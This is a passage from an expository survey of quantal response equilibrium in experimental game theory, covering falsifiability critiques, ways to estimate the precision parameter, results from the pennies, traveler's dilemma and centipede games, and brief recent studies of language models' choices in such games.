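Even a single-parameter logit model can be hard to refute. Haile and colleagues return to the game with actions A1, A2 and A3, in which A2 has a very low expected payoff if the opponent sometimes plays B2. Once λ is above a certain level, logit QRE gives A2 almost no probability. Varying λ can then split the remaining probability between A1 and A3 in essentially any way that leaves A3 at least as likely as A1. A close fit in this game shows little more than that people avoid A2 and prefer A3 to A1. Haile and colleagues therefore suggest computing all the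 predictions the model can make for a game before judging its fit.

### What the dispute is about

The two sides agree on the mathematics. Haile and colleagues write that their theorem "implies no critique of the QRE notion", and Goeree and colleagues accept that QRE in its most general form can fit any data. They disagree about how much weight to give the extra assumptions about the shocks. Goeree and colleagues call the critique irrelevant because researchers already assume independent and identically distributed shocks, as they do in ordinary logit and probit studies of individual choice.

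That is a good defense of the published applications, most of which use logit and could have failed to fit. But the assumption about shocks can be clearly false despite its common use, as the red and blue buses show for two actions that are alike. An experiment tests QRE and this assumption together, so a defender of QRE can blame the shocks if the data fall outside the 15% region. Data inside the region support QRE only to the extent that the region is small and other theories predict something different.

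Interpreting the shocks as private payoffs adds another testable assumption, that the shocks are independent across players. The players' choices should then be independent too. Haile and colleagues note that this can be checked only by looking at players separately, but researchers usually pool the players' data.

### Tests that compare games

An analyst who may choose new shocks for each game can fit the data from any game. Haile and colleagues therefore propose tests that limit how the shocks can change between games. Their strongest assumption, *invariance*, is that the shocks have the same distribution whatever the payoffs are.

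Suppose a player has the same three actions in two games, and the observed frequencies of the other players' choices imply these expected payoffs:

| Action | First game | Second game | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Under invariance, the player must choose X at least as often in the second game, because X has gained on both other actions and any shocks that made it best in the first game still do. The combined probability of X and Y must also be at least as high, because both have gained on Z. The probability of Y alone can rise or fall. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the shocks' distribution, and it allows the shocks to be larger for some actions than for others.

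Invariance is doubtful if larger stakes bring larger shocks. A weaker version assumes only that one player's shocks do not depend on another player's payoffs. In the pennies game, an experimenter could raise Row's payoff at Up-Left from 4 to 9 and leave Column's payoffs unchanged. If Row then plays Up more often, Left becomes less attractive to Column, so under this assumption Column cannot play Left more often. Many studies fit a new λ for each version of a game, so they do not test whether one distribution explains play in every version.

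Another test is to remove actions instead of changing payoffs. Suppose someone chooses X 60% of the time when only X and Y are available, and 70% of the time when only X and Z are. Under random utility, they must choose X between 30% and 60% of the time when all three are available. X cannot beat both Y and Z more often than it beats Y, and it must beat both at least 30% of the time because 60% and 70% add up to 130%. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that inequalities of this kind, which Block and Marschak had introduced, capture everything that random utility implies about choices from different lists. They hold even if the shocks are correlated, so they also apply to similar actions such as the two buses.

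In a game, however, removing one player's action usually changes how the others play, and with it the payoffs of the remaining actions. Haile and colleagues avoid this problem by using games in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. Removing some of the first player's actions does not change how the second player responds to the rest. They consider this approach particularly promising because it assumes so little about the shocks, but it works only for certain games.

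### Two ways to estimate λ

Whether logit QRE appears to fit also depends on the estimation method. Bland and Turocy compare two. The *equilibrium correspondence* method searches the curve of logit QREs for the point that makes the observed choices most probable. The *empirical payoff* method, which Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu introduced in a 2005 study of auctions, takes the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs, calculates each action's expected payoff under those beliefs, and fits λ as if each player were choosing among actions with fixed payoffs. This method doesn't require computing equilibria.

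If play is exactly at a logit QRE, the two methods give the same answer. With finite samples they can differ greatly, especially near a mixed Nash equilibrium. The table shows the results of both methods for three possible sets of observations from the pennies game, each written as the frequency of Up followed by the frequency of Left.

| Observed | Equilibrium method | λ | Empirical payoff method | λ |
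|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.72, 0.29 | 2.1 | 0.72, 0.32 | 1.9 |
| 0.52, 0.22 | 0.52, 0.20 | 32 | 0.61, 0.45 | 4.6 |
| 0.48, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.20 | infinite | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |

The last two rows describe nearly the same behavior, close to the Nash equilibrium of 0.50 and 0.20. In the last row, the equilibrium method yields an estimate of perfect precision, and the empirical payoff method yields an estimate of pure noise. Row plays Up slightly less often than Down, although Up appears to be better. This makes Left appear better for Column, who seldom plays it. With the empirical payoff method, any positive λ would therefore fit these choices worse than zero. Bland and Turocy report the same contrast for the final periods of a real experiment with these payoffs.

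In the pennies game, the empirical payoff method gives λ = 0 whenever Row plays Up in fewer than half the rounds, no matter how often Column plays Left. If both players mixed in the Nash proportions, this would happen in about half of all samples, however long the experiment. A researcher could then conclude that the players ignored their payoffs entirely when they were playing the equilibrium.

Bland and Turocy's general results explain why. The empirical payoff method returns the most random of all the mixes that would earn at least as much in total against the observed frequencies as the players' own choices did. Near a mixed equilibrium, all the actions in use earn almost the same, so very random mixes qualify. The equilibrium method avoids this because it accounts for how a change in one player's behavior would alter the other's payoffs.

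The problem also arises in games without mixed equilibria. Bland and Turocy simulated two versions of a small auction with two bidders, who tend to value the item less in the first version than in the second. The true λ was 16 in both. The equilibrium method gave median estimates of 16.1 and 16.2, while the empirical payoff method gave 12.9 and 15.0. A researcher using the empirical payoff method might therefore wrongly report that people bid less precisely when values are low. The method's main advantage is speed, which matters most in games with many players or types.

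### Predicting only the order of choices

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) drop the response function. They consider it inconsistent to assume that people who make mistakes also hold exactly correct beliefs, since even a fully rational player could solve the logit equations only approximately. In an M equilibrium, players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and their beliefs, right or wrong, imply the same ranking of those payoffs as the other players' actual behavior does.

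The result is a set of possible choices and a set of possible beliefs, with no parameter to estimate. In the pennies game, the choices are the same 15% region as before. Row can hold any belief that makes Up better, which is any probability of Left above 0.2, and Column can hold any probability of Up above 0.5. Row might expect Left 90% of the time while Column actually plays it 30% of the time. QRE does not allow this error, but it is allowed here because the correct belief would also make Up the better action.

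The coordination game has two M equilibria. In one, both players choose A more than half the time and believe the other chooses A with probability above 1/3. In the other, both choose B more than two thirds of the time and expect the same of each other. Together they cover about 36% of all profiles. In general, one M equilibrium covers at most the product of 1/K! over all players, where K is that player's number of actions. With two players and three actions each, that limit is 1/36, or about 3%.

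M equilibrium can therefore be refuted by choices alone, and also by reported beliefs. But it does not predict where in the region play will be, or how far play will move when a payoff change leaves the region the same. *S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that the set of choices can be unrealistically large even in simple games. It also considers the requirement on beliefs too strict, because players must rank even the inferior actions correctly, when identifying the best one might be enough. To get point predictions, Goeree and Louis propose a variant in which an action's rank determines its probability. For example, if both players choose their better action three times out of four, Up has probability 0.75 and Left 0.25.

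### Unknown dependence between shocks

Gui and Taşkesen model players who make the most optimistic assumption about how their own shocks are related. They prove that this model can also fit any interior profile if the analyst can choose which joint distributions each player considers possible. If the analyst fixes the distribution of each action's shock in advance and leaves open only how the shocks are related, the model rules out some behavior.

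The optimistic assumption makes a large difference in the example with payoffs of 1 and 2 and shocks that are both uniform on [−10, 10]. By choosing how the shocks depend on each other, an analyst could make the player choose the worse action 90% of the time. An optimistic player assumes that the shocks are exact opposites, since one action is then especially good whenever the other is especially bad. The player then chooses the worse action if its shock is above 0.5, which happens 47.5% of the time.

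More generally, if a player's shocks all have the same distribution, this model never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. Its predictions for the pennies game therefore lie inside the 15% region or on its edge. With uniform shocks on [−ε/2, ε/2], the predictions are the equilibria of the disturbed pennies game calculated earlier. For example, when ε = 1, Up has probability 0.714 and Left has probability 0.286.

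The analyst must fix the shock distributions in advance. With exponential shocks, for instance, the model gives logit choice with an extra weight for each action, and an analyst who chose those weights after seeing the data could match any interior frequencies. Falsifiability in Gui and Taşkesen's sense is also a weak requirement, since the model need only exclude some profile in some game.

The model also doesn't fully solve the red and blue bus problem. Gui and Taşkesen consider a train worth 1 and identical buses worth 0.9 each. With uniform shocks on [−0.5, 0.5], the probability of taking the train is 55% with one bus, 18% with ten, and close to 10% with very many. Logit with λ = 1 gives 52%, 10% and close to zero. The train keeps some of its share, but adding copies of the same bus still draws most travelers away from it. Identical buses should have the same shock, but the optimistic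 traveler assumes their shocks differ in whatever way makes the best option most attractive.

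## What experiments show

Most of the experimental evidence concerns whether a noisy equilibrium describes how often a group of people chooses each action. Less of it addresses the separate question of whether individuals behave as Harsanyi supposed, following private inclinations instead of randomizing on purpose.

### The pennies game in the laboratory

In an experiment published in 1995, Jack Ochs had paid subjects play the pennies game. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit QRE to the results, and *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy 2016) reproduced their estimates. At 1982 prices, a point was worth about 0.28 US cents to Row and about 1.11 cents to Column, so Row's large win paid the same as Column's win. The table lists the frequency of Up, then the frequency of Left, and λ is per 1982 cent.

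| Rounds | Observed | Logit QRE | λ | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.616, 0.383 | 1.85 | 0.500, 0.200 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 | 0.500, 0.200 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 | 0.500, 0.200 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | infinite | 0.500, 0.200 |

Turocy assumed 128 pairs of players and could not reproduce the published log-likelihood of −1,747 for the first block. That figure matches 1,280 choices in each role, or 80 per round.

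In the first 48 rounds, Row played Up more than half the time and Column played Left much more than a fifth of the time, as QRE predicts. In the first two blocks, Nash equilibrium fits the data worse than the assumption that everybody flips a coin. The main success of QRE is predicting the *own-payoff effect*, which is people's tendency to choose an action more often when its prize is larger. In Nash equilibrium, a larger prize should change only the opponent's behavior.

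The fit is uneven, however. In the first block, QRE overstates the frequency of Up by nine percentage points, about six standard errors if the choices were independent. In the last block, Up falls below one half, which no regular QRE allows, though chance could explain the shortfall because the block had only four rounds. The estimated λ is infinite only because the Nash equilibrium was the closest point on the curve. The subjects had not become perfectly precise, since they still played Left 28.5% of the time.

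### A larger prize, and risk aversion

In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published a version that subjects played only once, with payoffs in cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability 50% and Column plays Left with probability 12.5%. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) notes that 96% of the human subjects playing Row chose Top. About 16% of those playing Column chose Left.

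QRE correctly predicts the direction of the deviation from Nash equilibrium, but not its size. If both players have the same λ, QRE predicts Top at most about 85% of the time, whatever the value of λ. With payoffs in cents, matching both observed frequencies requires a λ of about 0.28 for Row and 0.045 for Column, which would make Row six times as precise. Nothing about the two roles suggests such a difference. A simpler explanation is that many Row subjects did not work out what Column would do. If they expected Column to mix evenly, they would have expected Top to pay 120 cents more.

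Risk aversion may also explain the misses, because payoffs in the theory account for players' attitudes to risk, while experimenters pay money. If players value money in proportion to its square root, Row's large prize in Ochs's game is worth only twice the small one instead of four times. The Nash probability of Left then rises from 1/5 to 1/3, close to what Ochs observed. Risk aversion alone leaves the probability of Up at one half, so noise is still needed to explain why Row favored it. It is also odd to assume that people are this risk-averse over a single cent.

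A game from a study by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, which Turocy also uses, separates the two influences better. Each player has a safe action that pays 160 or 200 and a risky one that pays 10 or 370:

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Top (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Bottom (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In any regular QRE, Column chooses the safe action less than half the time if the players care only about average earnings, but more than half the time if they value each payoff at its square root. Leaving out risk aversion can therefore reverse the prediction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey estimated risk aversion together with λ and reported that the combined model fitted a variety of matching-pennies games well, with similar risk-aversion estimates across games.

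Risk aversion does not improve the fit in every game, though. In the game with the 320-cent prize, square-root values make Top less attractive. The highest frequency of Top that the model can predict with a common λ then falls from 85% to about 75%, further from the observed 96%.

### Raising the stakes

Logit QRE predicts how stakes affect play if λ, measured in units of 1/cent, stays fixed. In the pennies game, multiplying every prize by four would have the same effect as raising λ from 1 to 4, which lowers the probability of Left from 0.39 to 0.23 and that of Up from 0.72 to 0.65.

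McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested the predicted effect of payoff size in asymmetric games whose only equilibrium is mixed, and found little support for it. The model fitted significantly better when they let λ differ between players. The first result is more damaging to the model because it concerns a prediction fixed in advance, whereas letting λ vary gives the model more freedom to fit the data.

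### The traveler's dilemma

Nash equilibrium can also fail to predict behavior that changes smoothly with an incentive. In the *traveler's dilemma*, two people each claim an amount between 80 and 200 cents. Both receive the lower claim, but the person who claimed less gets an extra R and the other loses R. If the other person claims more than 80, a player earns the most by claiming one cent less. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to claim 80, whether R is 5 cents or 80 cents.

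With noise, the size of R matters. Raising a claim by a small amount gains that amount if the other person's claim is higher, but it loses 2R if it moves past the other person's claim. If F(x) is the probability that the other claims less than x and f(x) is the density of claims at x, the gain per cent is

1 − F(x) − 2R f(x).

The best claim against someone who is equally likely to make any claim is 200 − 2R cents, as long as this is at least 80. That is 190 cents when R is 5 and 100 cents when R is 50. In a QRE the other person responds to the same incentives, so claims move further towards the high end when R is small and the low end when R is large.

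Monica Capra and co-authors published an experiment in 1999 that used six values of R. They fitted a single λ to all six and estimated it at about 0.12, with payoffs measured in cents.

| R, in cents | Nash | Logit QRE, average claim | Observed average in the final rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 183 | 195 |
| 10 | 80 | 174 | 186 |
| 20 | 80 | 149 | 119 |
| 25 | 80 | 133 | 138 |
| 50 | 80 | 95 | 85 |
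| 80 | 80 | 88 | 81 |

This is stronger evidence for QRE than a close fit in one game, since one parameter must account for claims near both ends of the range. Some errors are still large. At R = 20 the prediction is 30 cents too high, and the model cannot explain why average claims were lower there than at R = 25. Subjects in a session could also influence one another over the rounds, so six sessions provide much less independent evidence than the number of claims suggests.

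### The centipede game

Backward induction predicts that the first player in the centipede game will stop immediately. Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of first movers do so in laboratory experiments. People stop earlier when the potential payoffs reach thousands of dollars, but most first movers still continue.

McKelvey and Palfrey published the first such experiment in 1992. In the version with four decisions, 58 subjects played 281 games. For each decision, the table gives the payoffs in dollars if the player stops there, with Row's first, and the share of players reaching that decision who stopped. If nobody stopped, Row got $6.40 and Column got $1.60. The last column gives the stopping probabilities in the agent version of logit QRE at λ = 1.7 per dollar, which is close to the best-fitting value.

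| Decision | Payoffs from stopping | Backward induction | Observed | Agent QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's first | 0.40, 0.10 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Column's first | 0.20, 0.80 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Row's second | 1.60, 0.40 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Column's second | 0.80, 3.20 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

QRE reproduces the rise in stopping as the game goes on, but it predicts too much stopping at the start and at the end. It also fits Row's second decision poorly. Column stopped only 75% of the time at the last move, so continuing was worth an average of 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 6.40 = 2.20 dollars to Row, against 1.60 from stopping. With correct expectations and any regular response function, Row should have continued more than half the time, but Row stopped 65% of the time.

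This violation is not conclusive. Only 57 games reached the last decision, and Row would have been right to stop if Column stopped there more than 86% of the time, a threshold about two standard errors above the observed rate. If players valued money by its square root, continuing would also lose nearly all of its advantage. Still, the example shows that a model can fit the general pattern while players' choices contradict one of its assumptions. McKelvey and Palfrey originally explained the pattern differently, by supposing that about one player in twenty always continues out of altruism, which gives selfish players a reason to continue early on.

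### Asking for a whole plan

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, asked whether the way an experimenter collects choices changes them. They had 192 subjects play six centipede games, each with six decisions, in three ways:

- *Direct response.* Players move in turn and decide only when the game reaches them.
- *Full strategy.* Each player chooses between stopping and continuing at all three of his or her decisions in advance, which gives eight possible plans.
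- *Reduced strategy.* Each player chooses in advance where to stop first, or never to stop, which gives four plans.

The equilibrium outcome is the same under all three methods, but under QRE the number of listed options matters. If players chose at random, the game would end at the first decision half the time under the first two methods, but only a quarter of the time under the third. A mistake planned for the last decision also lowers the expected payoff only slightly if the game seldom gets that far, whereas a player who makes it after reaching that decision loses the full amount.

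Games ended on average at decision 3.86 with both direct response and full strategies, and at 4.00 with reduced strategies, where 7 means that nobody stopped. The delay was small but statistically significant against each of the other two methods.

Hu and colleagues had expected the effect because the *dynamic cognitive hierarchy* model predicts it. In that model, some players choose at random and each more sophisticated type best responds to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones. The model did poorly at predicting which games would show a large effect, since significant effects appeared in two of the three games where Hu and colleagues expected small ones. A hybrid that keeps the hierarchy of beliefs but replaces best responses with logit responses fit the data better, with an overall log-likelihood of −3,927, against −3,986 for agent QRE and −4,270 for the hierarchy without noise.

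The hybrid has one more parameter than agent QRE, but that alone cannot explain a difference of 59. The result supports QRE's assumption that players respond noisily, but counts against its assumption that they correctly anticipate one another. With full strategies, though, the two models fitted about equally well.

### Comparisons with other models

Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can fit any single game if the shocks are unrestricted, so comparisons across many games are more informative than one close fit. The best-known comparison is by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, who published results for twelve 2×2 games in 2008. Their 864 subjects played in groups of eight for 200 rounds, and every game had a single, mixed equilibrium. They compared Nash equilibrium with QRE and three other concepts:

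- *Action-sampling equilibrium*, in which players best respond to a small sample of the opponent's past actions.
- *Payoff-sampling equilibrium*, in which players compare small samples of the payoffs from their own actions.
- *Impulse balance equilibrium*, in which players shift towards whichever action would have been better last time, and give extra weight to losses.

Selten and Chmura ranked QRE fourth, ahead of Nash equilibrium only. In 2011 Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Goeree corrected errors in the calculations and found that Nash equilibrium was clearly the worst and the other four concepts performed about equally well. They also found in other data that the extra weight on losses was an important part of impulse balance's success. When they added this weight to the rival concepts, those did better than impulse balance.

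The corrected comparison gives good reason to reject exact Nash equilibrium as a description of average play in these games, but not to prefer QRE's explanation. Players who base their choices on a sample of a few past rounds also make errors that depend on payoffs, even without payoff shocks or correct expectations.

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) refits the twelve games with a model that allows the two players' choices to be correlated. The average misfit, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.0093 for logit QRE and 0.0040 for the new model. Logit QRE's misfit was already small, equivalent to missing each player's frequency by about five percentage points in a game where both players mix about evenly. The new model also has four parameters in a 2×2 game, where the four cell frequencies have only three degrees of freedom, so its closer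 fit to the data used to estimate those parameters is weak evidence that it describes behavior better.

Predicting choices that were not used to fit the model is a harder test. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) used this test to compare QRE with four other models in games that people play only once. The most accurate was *quantal level-k*, which combines noisy responses with limited reasoning about others. This agrees with the centipede results, and it makes sense that equilibrium expectations are least accurate when players have had no chance to learn.

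### What λ measures

The estimates of λ in McKelvey and Palfrey's original article differ from one game to another. They should be similar if λ measured a person's precision the way a vision test measures eyesight. Measured per 1982 cent, the estimates range from about 1.6 to infinity in Ochs's game. Turocy gives McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for two other experiments as about 1.3 for Barry O'Neill's four-action card game and 0.25 for a five-action game by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel.

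Even the ranking of the λ estimates depends on the units. When payoffs are measured in cents, λ is higher for subjects in Ochs's first three blocks than for O'Neill's. But winning instead of losing was worth about nine cents in O'Neill's game and about one cent to Ochs's Column players. Multiplying λ by this difference reverses the ranking, giving about 12 for O'Neill's subjects and between 2 and 4 for Ochs's.

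The centipede estimates raise a similar problem. With direct response, Hu and colleagues estimate λ at 0.013 per point. A point was worth two cents, so λ is 0.65 per dollar, well below the 1.7 that fits the 1992 data. But only one game in six counted for payment under each method, so λ is 3.9 per dollar of expected earnings, well above 1.7.

The estimate of λ also depends on the method. The empirical payoff method, which treats the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs, gives 1.01, 1.52, 3.34 and 0 for Ochs's four blocks, while the equilibrium method gives 1.85, 1.57, 3.31 and infinity. Estimates also vary widely in small samples. When Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 rounds each with a true λ of 1.5, the equilibrium estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2. Ochs's data come from far more choices, so sampling error is too small to explain the rise from 1.57 to 3.31. Some of that rise probably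 reflects experience.

Differences between people can also make λ appear to change when nobody's precision has. *Homogeneity Bias* points out that most studies estimate one λ for a whole pool of subjects. Suppose half of them have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 5:

| Gap between two payoffs | Share of the pool choosing the better action | Single λ that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.628 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 1.44 |
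| 3 | 0.909 | 0.77 |

As the gap grows, the precise half soon stops making mistakes, so the other half makes nearly all the remaining errors. A researcher who assumed identical subjects would conclude that people become less precise when more is at stake. This difference between subjects may partly explain the weak effect of stakes that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found.

An estimated λ is therefore best read as a summary of how strongly choices responded to payoffs in one experiment. It reflects the subjects' care and experience, the differences among them, the payment scheme, and anything the model leaves out, such as risk aversion or wrong beliefs. It can still help predict the results of a similar experiment, as the traveler's dilemma shows.

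### Language models

Several studies from 2026 apply the same methods to language models, with mixed results. Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 choices by six OpenAI models in Selten and Chmura's games. Logit QRE's average misfit was 0.243 when models played models, about 26 times the figure for people. It was 0.089 when Zhao and colleagues combined people's choice frequencies with those of models, though no person actually played a model. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four models on 144 games. Three of them responded to payoff gaps about twice as steeply as people did, on the assumption that the opponent mixes evenly. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated λ between 0.53 and 1.11 for five models in a bluffing game. A fixed rate of bluffing for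 each model predicted new choices at least as well as QRE, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun decline to interpret λ as a measure of rationality. Foster did not fit QRE but found the own-payoff effect in six models, which chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time when its prize was largest, much like people. When the payoffs were symmetric, the models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and their overall frequencies were close to one half only because Foster had varied the order.

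### Do individuals follow private inclinations?

Group averages can look like a mixed equilibrium even if no individual plays one. In the equilibrium of O'Neill's game, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time. Over 105 rounds, the 25 subjects in one role chose it 36% of the time and the 25 in the other role 43%, and the first group won 41% of rounds, compared with a predicted 40%. When James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalyzed the data, they found that many subjects' choices depended on earlier rounds. Professionals come closer to the equilibrium mix. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that leading tennis players won about equally often whichever side they served to, but switched sides too often for their serves to be random.

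In its simplest forms, Harsanyi's account does not predict that players will switch actions too often. If players had stable expectations and their payoff shocks were independent from round to round, their choices would show no pattern over time. If the shocks lasted across rounds, most players would keep choosing the same action. Switching too often looks more like the behavior of people who are trying to be unpredictable but misjudge what random sequences look like. But payoff shocks could also produce switching if players grow tired of an action after using it.

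The shocks would also have to be large relative to the prizes. In rounds 33 to 48 of Ochs's experiment, uniform shocks reproduce the observed frequencies if the difference between a player's two shocks can reach about 0.65 cents for Row and about 0.62 cents for Column. Both amounts are more than half of the largest prize, so Harsanyi's limit of vanishing shocks does not describe the experiment. Still, half a cent is a small amount of money, and a player might plausibly give it up to press the button they preferred at that moment.

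If the inclinations stay worth half a cent as prizes grow, play should move towards the Nash equilibrium, but McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little sign of this. Calculation errors that grow with the prizes would explain their result more easily, but players in Harsanyi's model do not make such errors.

Foster cites an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which subjects choosing between two lotteries could pay a small charge to let a computerized coin toss decide, and 29% did so at least once. Someone following a private inclination would have no reason to pay, so the result shows that some people randomize deliberately. It doesn't show how much of the mixing in games this explains, because most subjects never paid and none had an opponent to outguess.

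A more direct test would measure each subject's inclination before play, for example by asking which action they would choose if both paid the same. If Harsanyi is right, the answers should predict who plays Up when the two actions earn nearly the same, and should matter less as the prizes grow. An experimenter could instead create the shocks by privately telling each player about a small bonus for one of the actions. This would show whether people use threshold strategies when they have a reason to, but not whether similar inclinations affect play when there are no bonuses.
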